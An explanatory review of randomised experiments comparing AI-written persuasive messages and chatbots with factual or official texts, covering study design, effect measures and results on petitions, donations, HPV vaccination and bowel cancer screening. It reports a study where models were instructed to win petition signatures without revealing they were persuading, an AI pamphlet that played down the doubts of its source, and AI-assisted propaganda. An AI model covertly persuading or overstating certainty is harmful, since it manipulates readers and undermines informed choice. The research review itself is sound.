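# Do AI-generated messages change what people do more than factual text? The experimental evidence

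## What these experiments compare and how they are run

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an appeal for money, tell a story about a flooded town or argue with someone about vaccines. An AI message is a text or conversation that such a model produces to influence the reader. A factual text is a fixed page of information on the same issue, neutral or official in tone and identical for every reader. Researchers have begun to test, in randomised experiments, whether AI messages make people give money, sign a petition or back a policy. A few have also tested whether AI messages do this more than a factual text does.

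The interest in AI-generated messages comes largely from their low cost. In September 2023 DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website posing as an American news outlet, stopped copying other sites' articles and began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level and that its articles stayed as persuasive as before. American election campaigns now use models to answer voters' text messages. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that one supplier said it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held more than 20,000 conversations. Charities are at an earlier stage. *84% of charities use AI but only 23% use it strategically* (Lake, 2026) describes a survey of 118 people in the British charity sector, of whom 60% used tools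 such as ChatGPT and 23% used AI to shape funding bids. A health agency with a list of unvaccinated patients could send each of them a different message at very little cost.

AI-generated text is only worth using if it moves people more than what they would have read otherwise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this point, noting that the possible benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) draws a related distinction in older research, between whether a story persuades better than no message and whether it persuades better than another message on the same subject. Most published experiments on AI messages answer only the first question, because their comparison condition (what the other participants get instead)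 is nothing at all or a chat about something unrelated.

### A typical experiment

Researchers usually recruit through a company such as Prolific, which keeps a panel of people willing to take part in studies for money. British adults earned about £12 an hour in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), and American parents earned $2 each in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026). Before collecting data, careful researchers preregister the study by filing a public record of their hypotheses and planned analyses, so that they cannot later choose whichever analysis gives the result they like best.

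Researchers often keep the invitation vague on purpose. Powdthavee and colleagues called their climate study "Perspectives on Future Scenarios" to avoid attracting an unusual number of people with strong views on the climate. Researchers then check for bots and for people who click without reading. In the same study, participants failed the check if they agreed that they cycle from California to New York to work every day.

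Next the researchers ask for opinions on the issue, for example support for a petition on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for these early answers removes much of the noise caused by differences of opinion that existed before the study. But someone who has just answered a question about nuclear weapons may guess what the rest of the study is about. Not every experiment includes this step. Powdthavee and colleagues asked beforehand only for background such as age, income and political identity.

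A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a message. Some participants read a fixed page, while others chat with a model. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the chats averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes. The researchers gave the model written instructions, which participants did not see, to get a signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade. About a fifth of the participants instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

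Afterwards the researchers ask for opinions again, and in the better experiments they also measure a behavioural outcome, an action that requires participants to spend money, make an effort or give up some privacy. To sign the petition, participants had to enter a real name and email address. In the climate study, parents could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a reforestation charity. Economists call such a donation incentive-compatible because participants who give merely to please the researchers lose 50 cents.

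The session ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they were testing. Participants in these studies are especially owed one, because some have spent ten minutes with a persuader they could not identify. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models with human persuaders and did not tell participants during the study which they were talking to.

### Why random assignment permits a causal claim

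Suppose a charity puts a chatbot on its website and finds that visitors who use it give more than visitors who read the leaflet. The charity can't tell from this whether the chatbot increased giving, because people who open a chat about famine relief may have been ready to give before they arrived.

Random assignment rules that explanation out. Each participant has two possible donations. Y₁ is what they would give after reading the AI message, and Y₀ is what they would give after reading the factual text. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe because each person reads only one of the texts. But if a computer assigns the texts at random, each group is a random sample of all participants. The average donation in the AI-message group therefore estimates the average Y₁ of all participants, and the average in the factual-text group estimates their average Y₀. The difference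 between these averages estimates the average effect. People still differ in generosity, age and mood, but chance spreads those differences over both groups, including differences that nobody measured.

Even with random assignment, chance may put more generous people in one group than another, especially in a small sample, which is why an estimate needs a margin of error. The groups can also become less comparable if reluctant participants abandon a long chat more often than a short text. In the petition experiments, 4.0% and 2.9% of participants dropped out after assignment, with no sign that dropout varied by model or persuasion strategy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did find uneven dropout in two of their four experiments, so they recalculated the comparison between AI and human persuaders using unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI still had an advantage.

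### Measures of effect

An invented example shows how the usual measures relate. Five hundred people read a factual text, and 60 of them (12%) donate their bonus. Another 500 read an AI message, and 75 (15%) donate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points (pp) | 15 − 12 | 3 pp |
| Relative increase | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Odds ratio | (75 ÷ 425) ÷ (60 ÷ 440) | 1.29 |
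| Standardised effect (d) | 0.03 ÷ 0.34 | 0.09 |

The relative increase is the most striking figure and the easiest to misread. A rise from 1% to 1.25% is also a 25% increase, but it means one extra donor for every 400 people, compared with one for every 33 in the example. To estimate how many more donors to expect, a charity needs the difference in percentage points.

Odds compare the number of people who act with the number who do not, here 75 to 425 in one group and 60 to 440 in the other. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.29, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups. The first group had 25% more donors, so reading the odds ratio as "29% more donors" slightly overstates the increase. The error is small when few people act and grows when many do. If 62.5% and 50% had donated, the relative increase would still be 25%, but the odds ratio would be 1.67.

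The standardised effect, d, is the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.34, counting a donation as 1 and no donation as 0. Researchers use d mostly for opinions, where the units of the scale mean little by themselves. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and two groups differ by 0.3 points, d is 0.2.

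Researchers also use percentage points for outcomes other than the share of people who act. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, for example, report donations in percentage points of a £1 bonus, so a one-point increase means that participants gave an extra penny on average. That increase could come from a few more donors or from the same donors giving more.

All of these are estimates, and the confidence interval gives the range of effects compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. In the example, it runs from about −1.2 to +7.2 pp, so the AI message may have raised donations by more than half or lowered them slightly. With 2,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 0.9 and 5.1 pp, and the researchers could rule out zero effect.

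### How an AI message differs from a factual text

Random assignment can show that one message as a whole had a larger effect than another, but not which part of the message was responsible. An AI message can differ from a factual text in at least eight ways: who wrote it, whether it tells a story, its emotional tone, how closely it is tailored to the reader, whether it is part of a conversation, how much information it contains, whether it is meant to persuade, and how long the reader spends on it.

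Authorship may matter least of the things these experiments compare, although it attracts the most attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled experiments that compared persuasive messages from models and from people, and found an average difference of 0.02 on a scale much like d, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. What readers believe about the author also seems to matter little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot introduce itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human, and opinions on immigration moved equally far in both groups. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar finding.

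Any writer can choose story form, tone and tailoring, and communication researchers studied these choices long before language models existed. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use narrative or statistical evidence and whether to tailor a message to the audience's culture. The typical average difference was a correlation of about 0.10 (a d of roughly 0.2), so a large gain from turning a report into a story would be unexpected. The form that did better on average also did not reliably do better in the next study.

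A model that replies to objections also gives readers more information and holds their attention for longer than a static text does. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the models wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than most people spend on a leaflet. When the researchers limited the models to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. This suggests that the models' advantage came from the volume of information, although the restriction also changed message length and typing speed.

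AI messages and factual texts differ in intent, which is easy to overlook because it is set in the instructions to the model. A factual text is written to inform, whereas the model in a persuasion experiment is instructed to win a signature or a donation. A human copywriter with the same instructions would also write to persuade, so any gain over the factual text may come entirely from advocacy rather than from AI.

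In the study by Powdthavee and colleagues, the factual text on a greener 2050 is a list of twenty short statements, one of them that taxes need to rise to fund green initiatives. In the corresponding AI-written letter, a narrator looks out of an apartment window at vertical gardens, describes hiking among butterflies last weekend, and calls the tax rise "such a small price to pay". The letter differs from the list in its voice, its story, its warmer tone, its greater length and its open recommendation. If readers of the letter had given more, the study could not have shown which of these differences was the cause, and if they had given the same amount, one difference might have helped while another did harm. A much cleaner comparison in the same study uses a second letter, nearly identical in wording, that comes from the participant's own child instead of a stranger. A difference in giving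 between the two letters could only come from that personal framing.

Researchers can separate the effects of two features of a message by varying them independently. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) does this with charity appeals on social media. Each appeal is written by a person or a model and is personalised, generic or falsely personalised, which makes six kinds of post. Researchers can estimate the effect of the writer by averaging over the three levels of personalisation, and the effect of personalisation by averaging over the two writers. They can also test whether personalisation helps one kind of writer more than the other.

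The method cannot be applied to all eight ingredients at once. If each is either present or absent, there are 256 versions of a message, and some of those could not exist, such as a free conversation that is the same for every reader. This may not matter to a charity choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot as they stand, but it does matter if the charity wants to know whether a longer leaflet, or one with a better story, would have worked just as well.

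## Choosing the text that the AI message has to beat

The effect of an AI message is a difference between two groups, so it depends as much on what the other group gets as on the message. Suppose parents rate how likely they are to vaccinate a child, from 0 to 100. They average 42 after talking to a chatbot, 41 after reading an official leaflet and 29 after reading nothing. The chatbot's effect is 13 points compared with nothing and 1 point compared with the leaflet. Both figures are correct, and a simple sum connects them:

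(chatbot − nothing) = (chatbot − leaflet) + (leaflet − nothing)

13 = 1 + 12

An experiment without a leaflet group can only compare the AI message with the control group, a difference of 13. A health agency that already has a leaflet needs the difference between the AI message and the leaflet, which is 1, and it can't work that out from the 13.

### Four comparisons, from weakest to strongest

| What the other participants get | What it means if the AI message does better |
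|---|---|
| Nothing | The message moves people, or the time and attention that come with it do |
| An unrelated text or chat | Something in the message about the issue moves people |
| Neutral facts on the issue | The message moves people more than the bare information does |
| The best material already in use | Switching to the AI message would move people more than carrying on as before |

The first two comparisons usually differ little in practice. In a cancer-screening trial described below, people who read an unrelated story changed their answers by only about half a point out of 100, roughly what one would expect from people who had read nothing. An unrelated text does keep the other group busy for a similar time, so tiredness or the act of reading can't explain the result.

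The main difference is between comparing the AI message with an unrelated text and comparing it with neutral facts. Many people know little about carbon taxes or bowel cancer tests, so almost any text on the subject tells them something new and reminds them of it. A neutral text does both without arguing for anything. Powdthavee and colleagues, for example, compared their AI-written letters with a neutral list of twenty statements about a greener 2050.

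An AI message that beats material already in use has often beaten another attempt to persuade rather than a neutral text. Health agencies want people to get vaccinated and charities want donations, and both have had years to improve their leaflets.

Effects tend to shrink from the top of the table to the bottom, because each comparison text has more in common with the AI message than the one before. This order does not always hold. A neutral text that mentions side effects or higher taxes may reduce support, and the AI message will then look more effective compared with that text than with no message. An official leaflet may be so badly written that it has less effect than a plain list of facts. Researchers can detect these cases only if they also include a group that gets no message.

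### Early GPT messages against an unrelated text

In late 2022 it was still unclear whether a language model could write anything that would change people's opinions on a policy. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans, using OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The first experiment concerned a total smoking ban in public places. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of the ban. People recruited online wrote another 50 from the same instructions, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive writer. Each participant then read a message by the model, a message by a person, or a text on an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing or event licensing in a midsize town. Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

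The AI messages raised support by 3.6 points more than the unrelated texts did (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3). The difference was 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9) in the second experiment, on banning assault weapons, and 3.2 points (2.3 to 4.0) in the third, on a carbon tax, a larger child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration.

Messages by the lay writers did about as well, raising support by 3.4 points on smoking and 2.4 on assault weapons. (The third experiment had no human writers.) In another group, each participant read an AI message that someone had picked as the best of five. Those messages raised support by 5.0 points on smoking and 2.4 on assault weapons, but when Bai and colleagues pooled the two experiments, they could not be sure that the picking had helped.

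The effect sizes are out of date. OpenAI has replaced both models several times, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since found that models are more persuasive than trained debaters in conversation. But researchers still use the same design with newer models, and it has the same limits.

Nobody in these experiments read plain facts about smoking bans or assault weapons. If a page of statistics on second-hand smoke would also have raised support by 3.6 points, GPT-3's advocacy was no more effective than the facts alone. The comparison with lay writers can't test whether persuasion works better than information, because both sets of messages were written to persuade. It tests only the effect of authorship, and Bai and colleagues point out that professional campaigners might have written better appeals than the lay writers did.

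In the study by Bai and colleagues, readers rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers. In a further analysis, the impression that the writer had used facts and logic was associated with a larger change of opinion. Bai and colleagues warn that this type of analysis is weak evidence about causes. But if the facts in the messages caused the change, a fact sheet might have worked as well, and the study did not include that comparison.

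### Two chatbots against official vaccine pages

A trial at the University of Pennsylvania included the comparison that Bai and colleagues left out. It concerned the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical and some other cancers. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025; published in *JAMA Network Open*, June 2026) reports on 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. On average, the parents put the chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

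About a week after that first survey, the parents took part in one of four groups of roughly 324 people each:

- One group got no message.
- One group read HPV vaccine material of about 600 to 700 words from the health agency of their own country, such as the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or Britain's National Health Service.
- One group chatted with GPT-4o in its default style, with paragraphs and bullet points.
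- One group chatted with GPT-4o under an instruction to sound conversational and write no more than three sentences at a time.

Both chatbots had instructions to encourage vaccination and received the parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child. The parents had to spend at least three minutes on the official page or the chat. Immediately afterwards, they again rated how likely they were to vaccinate.

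| Message | Compared with no message | Compared with the official material |
|---|---|---|
| Official material | +13.5 points (d = 0.53) | – |
| Default chatbot | +12.1 points (d = 0.48) | −1.4 points (d = −0.05) |
| Conversational chatbot | +8.4 points (d = 0.33) | −5.1 points (d = −0.20) |

If the researchers had compared the default chatbot only with the group that received no message, they would have reported a gain of 12 points from a few minutes of chat. That is several times what Bai and colleagues found for policy opinions, and a health agency might well have ordered a chatbot because of it. But the default chatbot did no better than the official page. The confidence interval for d ran from −0.23 to 0.13, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

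The conversational chatbot did better than no message (confidence interval 4.3 to 12.5 points), which in most papers would count as a clear success. But it did worse than an existing web page, and the confidence interval for that difference (−9.4 to −0.7 points) excludes zero. A health agency that replaced its page with this chatbot would have had worse results, at least on what parents said immediately afterwards.

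Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, told Scheffler that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test" (*Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*).

Parents spent on average 69 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the official page, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. Uneven dropout doesn't seem to have biased the result against the chatbots either. After opening the survey, 39 parents in the default group and 33 in the conversational group left without giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the official-material group and 11 in the group without a message. Those who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general, so their absence would, if anything, make the chatbots look better. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically and kept all 1,297 parents in the analysis. The pattern was similar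 among the 930 who finished and passed every quality check. The chatbots also did no better than the official page on later answers or on actual vaccinations.

A much larger American trial gave a similar result. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* describes an experiment in October 2025 with 7,368 people who either had unvaccinated children or had no children yet. Some chatted with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, some read a CDC brochure and some chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the vaccine chat raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points, more than 70% of the chatbot's gain in both cases. The chatbot's remaining advantage of about 2 points was not statistically significant. It may be real, but it is much smaller than the chatbot's gain over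 the unrelated chat.

The chatbot in that trial did produce very large changes, of over 30 points, more often than the brochure. The researchers looked for this only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new trial. If the result is confirmed, an agency might use a chatbot for the few parents who would be strongly influenced by a conversation and give everyone else the brochure.

### Bowel cancer screening: a gain on one test and none on the other

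The Pennsylvania group used nearly the same design for bowel cancer screening, and this time AI beat the existing material on one of two outcomes. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened. Participants rated how likely they were to have a stool test, which people can do at home, within a year. They also rated how likely they were to have a colonoscopy in that time, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera after the patient has emptied it with laxatives.

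The trial again had four groups. The group labelled "no message" in fact read a short story about a cat and a dog in a storm, so it counts as an unrelated text in the ranking above. A second group read a patient page from the medical journal *JAMA* that summarises the official American screening recommendations. A third read a pamphlet by GPT-4.1. The model received the full text of the *JAMA* page, details such as the reader's age, gender, education and politics, and an instruction to write something persuasive of the same length, 642 words.

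The last group chatted with GPT-4.1, which received the same personal details. It was instructed to use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the material.

| What participants got | People | Average time | Stool test, gain over the story | Colonoscopy, gain over the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
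| Unrelated story | 247 | 3 min 44 s | – | – |
| Expert page | 232 | 3 min 37 s | 7.5 points (d = 0.35) | 5.3 points (d = 0.31) |
| AI-written pamphlet | 216 | 3 min 33 s | 12.9 points (d = 0.60) | 5.9 points (d = 0.34) |
| Chatbot | 220 | 6 min 33 s | 13.8 points (d = 0.64) | 4.6 points (d = 0.27) |

The expert page, the AI-written pamphlet and the chatbot all raised intentions to take each test compared with the story. Compared with the expert page, the pamphlet raised intentions to take a stool test by 5.3 points (d = 0.25) and the chatbot by 6.2 (d = 0.29). For colonoscopy, the differences were +0.5 and −0.8 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Even on the stool test, the expert page produced more than half of the gain over the story that the AI messages did.

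The stool-test advantage is probably real, but the evidence for it is not very strong. By chance, the people who read the expert page started out less willing than the others, at 28 points against 34 in both AI groups. The main analysis adjusts for these starting points. When Sehgal and colleagues instead compared each group's change from its own starting point, the pamphlet's advantage fell to 4.2 points, with a confidence interval that just touched zero. The chatbot's fell to 5.1 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 9.7.

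The chatbot took three minutes longer than the pamphlet and was not detectably more effective. The study recruited fewer than the planned 1,096 participants, and Sehgal and colleagues note that they have not shown the two to be equally effective.

The model worked from the *JAMA* page, so the pamphlets' advantage is unlikely to come from better information. It could come from their persuasive intent, their tailoring, or their slightly easier language, which took about nine years of schooling to read, compared with nearly eleven for the *JAMA* page. One pamphlet, for a 48-year-old conservative man in the suburbs, appealed to "faith, family, freedom" and said that his loved ones were counting on him. The *JAMA* page was not tailored to any reader and gave the harms of screening alongside the benefits.

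The pamphlet for this man also sounded more certain than its source. According to the *JAMA* page, computer simulations suggest that starting at 45 instead of 50 "may help some people live longer". In the pamphlet, this became a claim that experts agree and that starting at 45 could save even more lives. Two clinicians checked 100 of the trial's AI texts and judged all of them accurate, so this is a difference in emphasis rather than an error. But a text scores higher on a scale of intentions if it plays down doubts, and a health agency that wants people to make an informed choice might not regard every point gained that way as an improvement.

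It is unclear why AI beat the existing material here but not with the HPV vaccine. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best when an action is unfamiliar and easy, as a stool test is for many people, which would also explain the result for colonoscopy. The comparison texts also differed. The *JAMA* page is close to a neutral summary, which may be easier to beat than the official HPV material, which included a CDC page advocating vaccination, "Reasons to Get Vaccinated". That can't be the whole explanation, because AI did not beat the same *JAMA* page on colonoscopy. The two trials also used different models and asked about different decisions.

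A comparison text on the same issue also helps separate persuasion from politeness. People who have just read an argument for screening can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and some may answer to please them. People who have read about a cat and a dog can't guess as easily, so part of the gap between the groups may be politeness. Sehgal and colleagues therefore consider the comparison with the expert page more credible, since both groups could guess. Bai and colleagues cite research in which people rarely adjusted their answers this way in online surveys. The disagreement matters less with a strong comparison text, because any politeness should affect both groups.

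### A vaccine chatbot against usual care in China

The Pennsylvania trials have a strong comparison, but their main outcome is only what people say they intend to do. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a large trial in China, has a stronger outcome, the number of girls who had been vaccinated or had an appointment. Its comparison is weaker, because the comparison group received nothing extra.

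The trial took place in 2024 and covered 2,671 parents of girls in 180 classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. A computer assigned each class to one of two groups. Parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks. It drew its answers from a database of official Chinese health information, including where to get the vaccine and how to book it. Parents in the other classes got "usual care", meaning whatever vaccine promotion was already going on locally.

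After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. About three quarters of that difference came from appointments, which the parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and 1 in the other. The low number of vaccinations is not surprising, because parents had to pay for the vaccine and the version most of them wanted often had a waiting list of six months or more.

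This effect is impressive for a chatbot that most parents opened only once or twice, but its cause is less clear. Scheffler notes that ordinary public health material might have had a similar effect if parents had received it in the same way. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot group a link every four days to remind them to use it, while the other parents got no reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have increased interest in the vaccine.

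The parents' own answers fit that explanation fairly well. Stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% in the chatbot group and from 72% to 68% in the other. So the chatbot seems to have increased bookings without making more parents want the vaccine. Most parents were willing before the trial began. Perhaps they lacked a prompt, an answer to a practical question or the address of a clinic. Almost half of the parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine during the two weeks, compared with 18% of the others.

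The extra bookings were real, and an agency in a similar place could reasonably try the same package. But the trial is poor evidence that the package needed its AI part. A third set of classes would have helped to test this, if their parents had received a link every four days to an official page with the same facts and booking details.

### Keeping everything else equal

Even with a good comparison text, the two groups can differ in how they received the text, how long they spent on it and which facts it contained. The missing reminders are one example of such a difference.

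Time is the hardest thing to equalise. Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot did raise HPV vaccination intentions more than a CDC brochure, but parents also spent much longer with the chatbot. Their own trials required everyone to spend at least three minutes, but people still chose to stay longer with the chatbots. Whether that is a flaw depends on the study's purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a minute of chat has more effect than a minute of reading has to fix the time. If an agency sees holding people's attention as part of a chatbot's purpose, it makes more sense to let people leave when they like and record when they do.

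Facts are easier to equalise, at least for static messages. Giving the model the *JAMA* page to work from was a simple method that anyone can copy. Without that step, an AI message may do better because it contains a useful fact that the leaflet omits, and the agency could just add that fact to the leaflet.

A researcher who hopes that the AI will win can also tilt the comparison by choosing a weak text for it to beat. Researchers can guard against this by naming the text in the preregistration, explaining there why it is the best one available, and printing it in full with the results. Several comparison texts are better than one. Bai and colleagues used 50 messages by the model and 50 by people, so no single good or bad message could decide the outcome. The screening trial used only one expert page, so its result may partly reflect the peculiarities of that page.

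Even when the AI message is compared with a strong text, a trial still needs a group that gets no message. In the HPV trial, the default chatbot and the official page had almost the same results. Comparison with the parents who got no message showed that both had worked. Without that group, the similar results could have meant that neither had any effect.

### When nothing is the realistic alternative

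One good argument for the weak comparison is that many people never read the official material, so for them the alternative to a chatbot is reading nothing. The HPV trial kept a page in front of parents for three minutes, and 98% of those who answered the question said they had read it carefully, but a parent can throw away a leaflet that arrives by post. Sehgal and colleagues concede in the screening trial that compulsory reading may exaggerate what static material achieves.

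A small advantage in reach could outweigh the official page's small advantage in effect. In the HPV trial, the page had an effect of 13.5 points on those who saw it, and the default chatbot had an effect of 12.1. Suppose that outside the trial 10% of parents would read the page. Its average effect across all parents would then be 1.35 points. The chatbot would do better if 12% of parents used it (0.12 × 12.1 = 1.45).

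This calculation assumes that people who choose to read or chat respond like people who were required to, which may be wrong. It also assumes that a chatbot would attract more people than a page, and there is little evidence on this. In the HPV trial, it was the chatbots that people abandoned. In China, Hou and colleagues could confirm that 81% of the parents offered the chatbot had opened it, but those parents had agreed to join a study and received regular reminders.

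The argument is therefore a reason to measure reach, which a comparison with nothing does not do. Researchers can instead randomise whether people get a link to the chatbot or to the official page, using the same channel and number of reminders, and count everyone in each group whether or not they open the link. A third group gets no link, to show what people do without either. If people ignore the page but use the chatbot, this comparison will fairly favour the chatbot.

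Researchers at the University of Maryland plan to test an HPV chatbot online against a standard CDC pamphlet, according to UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computer studies. They then plan to run a second trial in clinical settings in Baltimore, including pediatricians' offices.

For some purposes, the right comparison is no message at all. A small charity with a new cause may have no leaflet for the AI message to beat. Someone who worries about propaganda wants to know what happens when a model sends out thousands of messages that nobody would otherwise have written. Without those messages, recipients would have read nothing on the subject, or something unrelated, such as a text about skiing, so the comparison that Bai and colleagues made suits that worry quite well.

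## Choosing an action to measure instead of an opinion

The Pennsylvania trials measured the gains from chatbots and leaflets on a scale from 0 to 100. A parent can move a slider from 27 to 40 with almost no effort and without booking an appointment. So once researchers have picked a comparison text, they have to decide what participants will do after reading, and how much effort or money it should take.

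### Outcomes ranked by their cost

| Outcome | What it costs the participant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated support | Nothing | Rating a carbon tax from 0 to 100 |
| Stated intention | Nothing yet | Rating the chance of vaccinating a child within a year |
| Effort | A few dull minutes | Clicking a screen up to 100 times to earn money for a charity |
| Signature under a real name | Some privacy, and emails afterwards | Signing a petition on a campaign's website |
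| Money | Cash the participant would otherwise keep | Giving away part of a £1 bonus |
| Medical act | Time, discomfort and often money | Having a child vaccinated |

The order is rough because the size of the stake matters as much as the type of action. Someone who dislikes marketing emails may find it easier to give away 10p than to share an email address. Some choices also look like gifts but aren't. For example, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues let participants decide which of two charities would get the money they had raised. A participant who switches charity gives up nothing, so that choice belongs near the top of the table even though real money changes hands.

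Actions that take more effort or money are harder to fake and closer to what a charity or health agency ultimately wants, but few people take the most demanding ones during a study. The Chinese vaccine trial, for example, had only 18 confirmed vaccinations. A signature is a reasonable compromise, because it takes some effort and enough people sign for researchers to compare groups with some precision.

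### From an intention to an act

People often fail to do what they say they will do. Surveys that ask about intentions and then follow people up are a poor guide to how much changing an intention changes behaviour, because many people who intend to exercise, for example, already do. Experiments are a better guide. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, a little over half as much.

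That ratio is an unreliable way to predict a particular message's effect on behaviour from its effect on intentions. The default HPV chatbot raised intentions by d = 0.48 compared with no message, which would convert to about 0.26 for vaccinations. But the ratio is an average over many kinds of act. It also comes only from treatments that had strengthened intentions, so it can't describe a message that gets people to act without changing what they intend. And a treatment may affect behaviour by other routes. A leaflet that strengthens a parent's intention may also include the clinic's phone number, and some parents may book only because they have the number.

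Most of the gap comes from people who mean to act and then don't. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call them "inclined abstainers" and list the ways they fail. Some forget. In one experiment Sheeran and Webb cite, 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Others miss the opportunity, have second thoughts when the moment comes, or never take a step that has to come first. Someone who intends to have a colonoscopy has to book it, keep the day free and take the laxatives, and can give up at any of these steps.

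A petition at the end of a survey is easy to sign because the link is on the screen and the conversation has just ended, so people have nothing to remember and little to prepare. Experiments that count signatures therefore measure what people do when acting is about as easy as it can be. The same message might have much less effect on something people have to remember to do days later.

### How the petition experiments counted signatures

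Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two preregistered studies with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. In each study, a computer assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions. One from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament called for action against the risk of nuclear war, and one from Compassion in World Farming called to "end suffering for mother pigs". Others concerned facial recognition, the voting system and the ban on asylum seekers working.

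After the conversation, participants said whether they wanted to sign a petition. Those who said yes could go on to a petition page, where they had to fill in their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and click a button to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished every step. This excludes people who said yes out of politeness and then decided not to sign.

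The participants' details went to the petition website, and the researchers kept no copy. This protected privacy, but it meant the researchers could not check for invented names. Invented names would exaggerate the effect only if they were more common after a persuasive chat than after a neutral one. That is possible, since someone who feels pressured may well give a throwaway address.

Unlike a rating, a signature has consequences that matter when planning a similar test. By the time participants learned the experiment's purpose in the debriefing, the organisation already had their email addresses.

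Study 1 took place in September 2025, with 8,000 people and five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It measured three behaviours besides the signature. Participants could donate any part of a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4, an amount set by a computer. They could click a screen repeatedly to earn the organisation 3p per click, up to £3. They could also leave the money they had raised with the organisation or redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

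Study 2, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants and used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its main outcome was the signature. Participants also chose whether 25p of charity money went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI conversation compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| **Study 1** | |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 pp (about 8p) |
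| Clicks for the organisation | +2.3 clicks (about 7p) |
| Left the money with the organisation | +11.3 pp |
| **Study 2** | |
| Signed the petition | +19.7 pp |
| Directed 25p to the organisation | +6.1 pp |

The effects on signing are large. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were comparable and in many cases larger. But the earlier experiments varied widely, and their own participants were paid to stay for the whole conversation, unlike people approached by a canvasser.

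The clicking result is the least reliable because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. The donation result is more reliable but concerns a few pence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later raised money for Save the Children in a similar way and found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers.

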